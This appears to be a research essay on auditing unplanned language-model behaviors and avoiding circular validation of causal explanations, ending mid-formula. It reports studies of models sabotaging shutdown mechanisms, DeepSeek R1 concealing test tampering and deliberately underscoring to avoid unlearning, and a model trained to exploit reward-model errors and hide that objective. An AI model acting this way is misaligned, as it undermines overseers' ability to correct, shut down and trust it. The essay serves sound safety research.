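# Finding the true causes of unplanned language model behaviors without relying on the method under test

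## How language models acquire unplanned behaviors, and how audits explain them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly adding a plausible continuation to the text so far. Its developers write very little of its behavior by hand. They choose data and a way of scoring output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the output fits the data or scores well. No one decides what each parameter does, so finished models have *unplanned behaviors*, things they regularly do that their developers did not set out to teach. Some of these behaviors affect safety, and others are trivial, such as the growing number of goblins in the metaphors of successive OpenAI models, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for sounding nerdy.

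An *auditing method* is any procedure that examines a model or its training data and proposes what the model does and why. Many such methods now exist, but it is much harder to establish that an explanation is correct than to propose one, partly because a behavior can come from many sources.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the whole training process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining and midtraining, followed by a short extension that lets the model handle longer documents, and then three kinds of post-training. They also released their checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in training. Each training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines its random elements, such as the starting parameters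 and the order of the data.

In **pretraining**, the model learns to continue ordinary text, in Olmo 3's case up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read that much text, and the model learns some things from it that nobody chose to teach. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects the models that train on it. They pretrained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. They then gave both models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. The researchers had replaced the removed text with repeated documents, so the two runs differed in slightly more than their AI content. But a third model,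 trained with invented documents about well-behaved AIs added as about 1% of its data, picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, which repetition cannot easily explain.

What a model learns in pretraining can persist through post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless conduct, the third model was still at 9% and the ordinary one at 34%. Pretraining can also have much more specific effects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report issued with the model in 2025, describes an early checkpoint that sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional company from one of Anthropic's own experiments. Anthropic attributed this to about 150,000 published transcripts of that experiment, which had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction.

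**Midtraining** has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialized data. The Olmo 3 team included instructions and worked reasoning in this phase to prepare for post-training. A habit that seems to come from post-training may therefore have begun in midtraining.

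Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. It usually begins with **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Developers assemble these examples from many datasets, each built for its own purpose and each with accidental regularities. If one coding dataset uses formal vocabulary, the model may learn to treat formal vocabulary as a request for code. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, call the result "chunky" and found apparent cases in models from several leading developers. Asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Omitting a dataset can also cause problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 complied with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally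 left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts, though it did not think this was the sole cause.

Much SFT data is now *model-generated training data*, meaning text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. This data is cheap to produce and often good, but a model trained on it can learn the source model's quirks along with its skills.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of responses, one marked as preferred. The trouble is that preferred responses differ from rejected ones in many ways at once. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, show why this matters with a standard result. If training maximizes a reward *r* while a penalty of strength *β* keeps the model near its starting point *π₀*, the best possible outcome is

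*π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )*

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. In words, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO never computes *r* separately, but it aims at the same solution. Now suppose that the reward is a sum of contributions from independent properties: accuracy, say, but also length and flattery. Every contribution enters the exponent in the same way, and the formula has no means of telling a property the developers wanted from one that tended to come along with it. Real properties are rarely independent, so the decomposition is an idealization. The side effects are real enough. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Olmo 3's preference data left a model easier to trick into harmful answers than it had been after SFT, and Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that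 OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the family, began during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused.

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model writes its own responses. A *reward signal*, a number attached to each response, determines which responses training makes more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer. For matters of taste, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human judgments. If the reward model consistently overrates something, the main model will produce more of it. Developers may then reuse those responses as SFT data, as happened with the goblins, which carries the quirk from one stage into another.

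For the same reason, a behavior may become visible at a different training stage from the one that caused it. For example, according to Ettinger and colleagues, if midtraining data contain a benchmark's test questions, RL with a meaningless reward can improve scores on that benchmark as much as RL with a correct reward.

### What auditing methods read and what they report

Some auditing methods use only the model's output. In *behavioral probing*, an AI agent talks with the model and looks for odd behavior. Petri, a widely used agent, expands short written scenarios into long exchanges and scores the transcripts for concerning or bizarre behavior. Murray and colleagues built SURF, a different kind of search that starts from a description of a failure, such as "contradicts the user without cause". SURF generates a few hundred prompts by combining simple attributes ("the query is in Russian"),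 has a second model score the responses from 0 to 100, and then uses the attributes that led to the highest scores more often. After several rounds, it produces a set of prompts that reliably trigger the failure. These prompts are good evidence of what the model does but provide little evidence of why it does it.

Other methods read *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text.

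- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations, using examples with and without some property. Its output is a score for how strongly the property is present. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with behavioral probing.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into a large number of "features", often hundreds of thousands or more. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active, and the auditor gets a list of the features active on a given prompt.
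- *Steering* changes the activations. A typical recipe subtracts a model's activations on dishonest responses from those on honest ones and adds the difference back in while the model writes. The auditor then compares the responses with and without the change.
- An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It reports in ordinary sentences, which makes it the easiest of these tools to read.

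All of these describe the model as it is now. Only *training-data attribution* directly examines how the model was trained. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior and returns a ranked list of examples, or a pattern they share. TURF, a companion to SURF, produces explanations consisting of a trigger in the prompt, the behavior that follows, and the data in which the two appeared together. Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, an open model that had been through SFT and later stages, but searched only the SFT data. This was partly justified, because many of the correlations they studied persisted through later training, but the search could not find causes in the data from other stages.

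### Planted behaviors come with an answer key

Researchers mostly test these methods on *planted behaviors*, which they have trained into a model on purpose. Because they know what they did, they can mark an auditor's explanation right or wrong.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test, an auditing game run at Anthropic. A "red team" invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They meant to plant a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even where users would not want it. They also trained the model not to admit to this objective.

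The model could have learned 47 separate tricks from training on 47 behaviors, rather than a general objective, so the red team ran experiments to establish the answer key. The model also exploited the five errors it had only read about, as well as new ones described in news articles in the prompt. When the researchers repeated the training without the synthetic articles, these effects were much weaker.

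Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behavior to known reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model parameters and training data | An autoencoder feature related to reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model parameters and training data | Catalogued odd behaviors, then found a similar feature | 31 |
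| 3 | Same, but no autoencoders | Supplied the opening words of answers to draw out hints, then searched the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send prompts | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The fourth team saw plenty of strange behavior, but Marks and colleagues attribute its failure largely to the number of hypotheses it could not rule out. For example, the team could not tell whether someone had trained the model directly to do each strange thing, a question that inspecting the training data would have settled.

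The researchers were cautious about crediting sparse autoencoders for the results in the table. They later found that ordinary semantic search, given the same prompt that Team 1 had used, also turned up the incriminating articles without using the model. Autoencoders did succeed in some cases where this search failed, such as when the auditor starts from a recipe with chocolate in it. Four teams of different sizes are also too few to rank methods. In this game, unusually, the cause of the behavior was written in the data in plain English, which helped everyone with access to it.

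Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russian interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor is an AI agent, so the test can run thousands of times. After each investigation, the agent submits ten guesses, and another model checks whether any matches the planted behavior. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only chat and 58.0% with the best of the 13 tool configurations, in which an auxiliary model wrote varied openings for the target to complete. Success varied with how the researchers had planted the behavior, and *The model organism lottery* found that such training choices affect several interpretability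 tools strongly and unpredictably.

Even here, the answer key needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model, Qwen3-14B. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had required only that each of their Llama-based models show its behavior more strongly than the original, so the two results are compatible. But an auditor could lose marks for missing a behavior that hardly appears. The original Llama model also had quirks of its own, and an agent that correctly reports one of them gets no credit.

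### Behaviors without an answer key

Those leftover quirks are unplanned behaviors. The benchmark cannot grade explanations of them, and nobody can tell whether an explanation is right from the explanation alone. For example, Haiku 4.5 denied that 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues suggest that something about the question set off a habit of rebuttal learned in post-training. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not published the data, and nobody there planted the habit and recorded how they did it. One auditor might report an active feature for trick questions, another might list quiz items from the training set, and either account could be wrong even if it were fluent and detailed.

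High scores on planted behaviors are only partly reassuring, because a method could do well on every available test and still fail on the cases developers need it for. Marks and colleagues expect real objectives to arise from a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data that may never state them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow, deliberately planted behaviors may be easier to audit than ones that emerge diffusely.

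Testing a method on an unplanned behavior requires a *reference standard*, which is the best available verdict on the behavior's true cause reached without that method. Evidence for this verdict can come from four sources. A developer's postmortem, a published account of why a behavior arose and what the developer did about it, can draw on internal records that outsiders never see. Comparing training stages, using successive checkpoints or a pipeline with one stage omitted or replaced, can narrow down which stage introduced the behavior. Counterfactual retraining repeats the training with only the suspected data removed or altered, to see whether the behavior disappears. Controlled reproduction introduces the suspected cause into a separate model to see whether the behavior appears there.

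## What it means to say that something caused a behavior

Most of this evidence comes from changing something and seeing whether the behavior changes. That approach reflects an *interventionist* view of causation, in which a cause is roughly something one could change to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the main versions, including those of the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a language model, this means that *S* causes behavior *B* if changing only *S* would change how often *B* occurs.

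### Changing one thing alone

The difficult part is "and nothing else". A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Watching the needle therefore helps predict storms, but pushing it down will not produce one. Pearl's notation distinguishes seeing a low needle from forcing it down. P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm given that the needle is low, which is higher than usual. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability after someone has forced the needle down, which is the same as on any other day.

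Training data can mislead in the same way. Suppose one dataset taught a model both to flatter users and to use exclamation marks. An auditor who saw the two together might conclude that the exclamation marks caused the flattery, but a model trained on the same data with every exclamation mark deleted would still flatter users.

Woodward therefore sets conditions on what counts as an intervention. Among other things, it may affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. A drug trial without a placebo fails this test, because patients may improve just from receiving treatment. Tice and colleagues replaced their filtered text with repeated documents, and the repetition could itself have affected the model's behavior. Leaving the gap would have shortened the training, which could have affected it too. Removing data always has some side effect, so experimenters have to choose one that is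 unlikely to affect the behavior they are studying.

The definition does not require that anyone can make the change. Nobody can move the moon to check that it causes the tides, but the theory of gravity predicts what would happen. There is no comparable theory of how language models learn, and retraining a large commercial model would cost too much, so a claim about its pretraining can have a clear meaning while its truth remains unknown.

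### The effect of a set of training data

For training data, the definition can be written as a formula. Let *D* be all the training data, *S* the part under suspicion, and *D∖S* everything else. Let *M(D)* be the model that results from one training run on *D*, and let *b* be the rate at which a model shows behavior *B* on a fixed set of prompts. Then

*effect(S) = E[ b(M(D)) ] − E[ b(M(D∖S)) ]*

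*E* is the expected value, here the average over many training runs that differ only in their random seed. We average because two runs on the same data can produce different models. If models trained on all the data flatter users in 30% of answers on average, and models trained without *S* do so in 12%, the effect of *S* is 18 percentage points. A negative effect would mean that training on *S* reduced the behavior.

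Researchers use a similar standard for training-data attribution. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats retraining without *S*, under the same procedure, as the natural ground truth. However, it measures the model's error on a test example (its *loss*) rather than the rate of a behavior.

An average can hide differences between models trained with the same recipe. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to a small set of points and found one point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. An average rate of 50% could describe a recipe in which every model misbehaves half the time, or one in which half the models always misbehave and the rest never do. A developer about to release one of those models would want to know which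 case applies. An effect of zero also does not prove that *S* was irrelevant, since other data may have been enough to produce the behavior alone.

### One model or a whole recipe

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "Jones's smoking caused his lung cancer" is about a single case. The first can be true even if the second is false. The formula above is a general claim about what a *recipe*, meaning a dataset and a training procedure, tends to produce.

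Auditors often want to know about a single case, because they have one checkpoint in front of them and want to know why it behaves as it does. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that standard attribution methods cannot answer this. Such methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, and the chance differences between runs are not attributable to the data at all. Their solution is to fix the seed, *r*, so that training on the same data always gives the same model:

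*effect(S, r) = b(M(D, r)) − b(M(D∖S, r))*

This quantity does not require averaging, and averaging it over many seeds gives the general effect again. To test their attribution method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The method's predictions of the resulting loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of actual retraining, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. However, loss is simpler to predict than a behavior such as flattery. Outsiders could also rarely repeat this test on a commercial model, because they would need its training data, the order of that data, and the seed.

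The general and single-case answers can differ. Suppose ten runs on the same data, which includes *S*, produce two models that insult users, and the developer releases one of them. Suppose also that no run without *S* produces such a model. *S* is then a cause of the insults under this recipe. But it does not explain why the released model insults users and eight of the others do not, because all ten trained on *S* and differ only in their seed.

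### Rather than what?

Both answers in this example are correct because they answer different questions. One question is why the model insults users *rather than behaving like a model trained without S*. The other is why it insults them *rather than behaving like the other models from the same recipe*. The interventionist definition always involves such a contrast, because it measures an effect as the difference between two stated situations.

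The choice of contrast can also change the size of an effect. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 14 percentage points more often than the filtered model, and ordinary discussion of AI caused that gap. The ordinary model chose it 36 points more often than the model also trained on invented documents about well-behaved AIs, and the absence of those documents caused that gap.

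Interventionists accept that an absence can be a cause. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering would have kept it alive. In the same sense, Anthropic's accidental omission of a fine-tuning dataset helped cause early versions of Claude Opus 4 to comply with harmful system prompts.

A causal question also needs to specify what the behavior is being contrasted with. "Why did Haiku 4.5 deny that 5+8=13?" could mean "Why did it deny the sum instead of confirming it?", which a general habit of rebuttal might explain. It could also mean "Why did it deny this sum and not some other?", which a general habit cannot explain.

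### Levels of cause

Even with a fixed contrast, a behavior can have several true explanations, because one could intervene at several points between the developer's choices and the model's output. The Claude Opus 4 case illustrates five of them.

| Level | What one would change | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model receives | A system prompt asking for harmful conduct |
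| Internal computation | Activations or parameters of the finished model | Whatever internal features led from that prompt to compliance |
| Training data or reward | The examples, or the way of scoring responses | The absence of a dataset containing such prompts |
| Training stage | Whether a stage takes place, and in what form | Supervised fine-tuning, where the dataset belonged |
| Developer's decision | The choices and checks behind the training | An accidental omission |

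These answers are compatible. The omission removed a dataset, fine-tuning without it produced a certain set of parameters, and a model with those parameters complied when it received a harmful prompt. The most useful answer depends on who is asking. A customer can change the prompt today, whereas a developer planning the next model would rather fix the data or the process that lost it.

Using evidence from one level to answer a question about another causes problems. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to the input, to internal components and to training data. The three often use similar mathematics but answer different questions.

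Suppose an auditor steers a model by subtracting a "deference" direction from its activations, and the model stops complying with harmful prompts. This is good evidence that something along that direction drives the compliance now. But the model could have learned the direction from pretraining text, preference pairs or a reward, and the steering result would look the same in each case. Similarly, an auditor who knew which training data produced a behavior would still not know where in the network to find it.

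Experiments on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, show how much researchers can learn about a behavior's causes without tracing them back to the training data. In *Why did my model do that?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) gave R1 a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of itself, admitting that it had tampered with a test. Asked later whether anything suspicious had happened, R1 concealed the tampering 46.9% of the time. When the note was attributed to a human employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4%. Concealment also fell, to 33.0%, when the researchers repeatedly regenerated any sentence in R1's written reasoning that mentioned the note's source. They tentatively concluded that R1 was being consistent with what it took to be its own past conduct. Other models reacted much less to the change of source, but neither experiment shows what in R1's training made it different.

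### A worked example: why some models resisted shutdown

Changing a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model, so researchers can test prompt-level explanations thoroughly. In a well-known case, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research (*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, 2025) gave models a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It sometimes did so even when the prompt included the words "allow yourself to be shut down".

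The model may have valued its own survival, or it may have been given two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without being told clearly which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to distinguish between these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

The researchers built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to call a command repeatedly to receive its problems, then submit all the answers at the end. The third call revealed that the next one would shut the machine down, so complying meant abandoning the task. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made that call as its next action. They ran each version 1,000 times.

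| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last two rows matter most. If the model had been protecting itself, the threat of deletion should have increased resistance, and finishing the math should have made little difference. Ranking the orders or removing the conflict between them should have ended the resistance if that conflict was the cause, and both did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these last three versions, over 500 runs each.

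The 93% non-compliance in the first row includes runs in which Gemini only tried to save its work or looked at a file, so it is not a sabotage rate and can't be compared with Palisade's 79 out of 100. The clarified prompt ranked the orders and also added an instruction to keep calling the command, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept shutdown by doing nothing. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from the added instruction.

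Google DeepMind acknowledges that the result does not rule out a mild preference for staying on, which a clear order might override. It claims only that this test is too sensitive to wording to count as good evidence of such a preference.

Palisade had already considered the ambiguity explanation and thought it insufficient. Schlatter and colleagues tried four clearer prompts, the strongest of which said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. In a later paper they tested thirteen models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports the main figures. Without any instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown mattered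 even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% with the strongest wording.

The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own test, they worked less well than its own prompts did. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication by BlueDot, tested prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's using Palisade's software and measure of sabotage. In that setup, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's prompt and in none under the prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's. The true rate for the latter could still be as high as about 3%, but the wording of the prompts clearly explains much of the disagreement.

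When Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade warned models that they would "never run again" after a shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. A similar warning from Google DeepMind had no effect. The prompts may explain the difference, since Palisade added its warning to one that already left room for resistance, and Google DeepMind added its own to one that did not. Under Woodward's definition, the effect of a cause can depend on background conditions, so a threat of deletion might matter only when the instructions leave the model some latitude. Palisade's researchers also thought that the models had probably recognized the warning as fictional.

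Grok 4's 67% is also ambiguous. It could mean that Grok 4 has a stronger tendency to resist, or that the new wording did not make the priority clear to it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues ran into the second problem in another test, where documentation stated that any model scoring above 50% in math would lose its abilities through "unlearning" instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs. Adding a sentence saying that the testers wanted to measure its maximum ability reduced the rate only to 34.9%, and R1's written reasoning often acknowledged the sentence but then justified scoring low anyway. More thorough rewording brought the rate down to 4.2%. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they might have wrongly concluded that confusion explained only about half of the behavior.

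Ambiguous instructions are therefore a well-supported explanation of why o3 and Gemini resisted under some prompts and not others. They cannot explain why o3 resisted when Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never did in the same initial tests. That difference must lie in the models, most likely in their training. Palisade suspects reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for getting around obstacles to finish a task. But neither group retrained a model to test this. *Help keep AI under human control*, a Palisade Research fundraising appeal from December 2025, says the field has yet to work out how training shapes a model's motivations.

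## When a method confirms its own findings

Testing claims about training directly takes a lot of resources, so researchers often support them with more evidence of the kind that suggested them. This risks *circular validation*, which is confirming a cause with the same tool, data or assumptions that first pointed to it. It can happen even when an auditor uses two different instruments, if they share inputs or assumptions.

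### The same data

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before anyone audited language models. A brain scan typically measures activity at about 100,000 points, called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to some condition and analyze only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for both steps "double dipping". Double dipping is an error whenever the selection would make an effect appear even if none existed.

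They demonstrated this with scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier seemed to identify both the task and the category of object more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they kept the test data out of the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, and so did accuracy for the task in the real scans. Accuracy for the category fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but smaller than it had seemed.

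The mistake is easy to miss because the classifier was trained and tested on separate data, but the test data had already influenced the choice of voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion could be small or affect only a side result.

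Interpretability researchers also choose from a huge number of candidates. Suppose 1,000 features have no effect on a behavior, and each measurement is pure noise with standard deviation *σ*. The largest measurement will average about 3.2*σ*, which would look highly significant if someone reported it alone. The same feature's expected effect on fresh prompts is zero.

OpenAI's work on *emergent misalignment* has some of this structure. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

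1. They measured how much each feature's activity rose after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that bring out the misbehavior.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers to the same 44 prompts.
4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active to work out what each represented.

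The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

Wang and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the ten features and to measure their effects, so the reported effects are probably somewhat inflated. The choice of features looks sound. When they repeated the first step with only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm still ranked in the top 100. They also steered on a broader set of prompts, where different features produced different kinds of misbehavior. But they acknowledge that they don't know how well the steering step would work without prompts already known to elicit the problem.

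### The same instrument

Fresh prompts would not remove another dependence in this study. The same autoencoder proposed the feature and supplied the direction for steering.

The ranking shows only that a feature became more active after fine-tuning, which is also true of many harmless features. Steering can show more: that a push in the feature's direction is enough to make an ordinary model misbehave. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar procedure on four open models. They found that only 20% of their candidate features produced misalignment when steered, and that a feature's place in the ranking did not predict whether it would.

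Steering a model into a behavior does not show that fine-tuning causes the behavior by shifting the model's activations in the same direction. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best induced misalignment in two of their models did not reliably suppress it in fine-tuned versions when steered the opposite way. These features could produce the behavior without being the main way fine-tuning produced it. Steering also does not prove that a feature's label is correct, since a direction that makes a model talk like a cartoon villain might represent toxic people, fiction, or something that overlaps with both. Nor does it identify the training data that created the direction.

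A *natural language autoencoder* goes further, because its check on itself is part of its training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built this tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it in English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

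*FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²*

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the average. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a high score does not show that the description is true. A cloakroom ticket lets the attendant find your coat without describing it. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, reached the same conclusion about his own results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, and that he took this mostly as a sign that "the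 cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

The descriptions do contain many falsehoods, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations and discuss at length. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes are more reliable. For the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports accuracy of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several neighboring words.

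More training does not seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained autoencoders for three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. In each, more than 75% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. However, a separate model that read only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. False claims can also help with reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which the reconstructor depends on the wording of a false claim.

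Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked some descriptions by intervening on the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the verbalizer's description suggested a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference. The model switched its rhyme about half the time. In another test, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number, but editing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers much more common. The second result is more impressive because the edit did not mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the answer, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward one kind of output, rather than a belief about rewards.

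### Different instruments, shared assumptions

Agreement between several tests is reassuring only if the tests could fail independently. This is hard to arrange, as Anthropic's work on whether a model privately suspects it is being tested shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot check their autoencoder's descriptions of such suspicion against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They instead compared test transcripts with real use, steered the model toward or away from awareness of testing, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, all of which ought to affect its suspicions. The descriptions mostly changed as expected. They showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any.

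However, Šekrst and Geld point out that a different internal state would pass all three tests. If the model merely registered that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark, the descriptions would change in the same way. The tests give good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use, but interpreting it as a belief is an assumption common to all three.

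Two instruments can also share an input. If a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle both find "Russia" in a model's activations, the finding is less likely to be due to a fault in one of them. But neither analyzes the training data, so their agreement is not evidence about where "Russia" came from.

### Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes responded to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a despairing user who wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

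Anthropic first described this case in the model's system card. Its researchers used an activation oracle to produce a description at each word of the prompt. The description at "next", well before "vodka", included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". The one at "sitting" described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". The researchers then examined four more transcripts, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In these too, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The system card's section on language switching ends there, with no proposed cause in the training data.

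Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the supervised fine-tuning data because the references to Russian appeared so early and so persistently. They thought some examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would benefit from spotting slight traces of translation and working out the original language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

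| Evidence | Relation to the first reading | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions for four more transcripts | Same instrument, new data | The pattern is not peculiar to one prompt |
| The "Russia" feature | Different instrument, same activations | The model represented something Russian before "vodka" |
| A Russian reply even with "champagne" in place of "vodka" | No use of activations | The word "vodka" was not necessary |
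| Malformed fine-tuning examples | No use of activations | Training included a plausible cause |

The activation oracle in the system card and the natural language autoencoder in the later paper are very likely the same tool, or versions of it, so they should probably not count as two instruments. The oracle produced free-form descriptions, Anthropic promised to explain its training in forthcoming work, and the later paper analyzes the same five language switches.

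The malformed data is the only evidence in the table that bears on training, and it is independent in an important way. The autoencoder told the researchers what to look for, but it could not put the examples into the dataset. How much the discovery proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed even if the hypothesis was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the discovery multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis by

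*P(finding such data | it caused the switching) / P(finding such data | it did not)*

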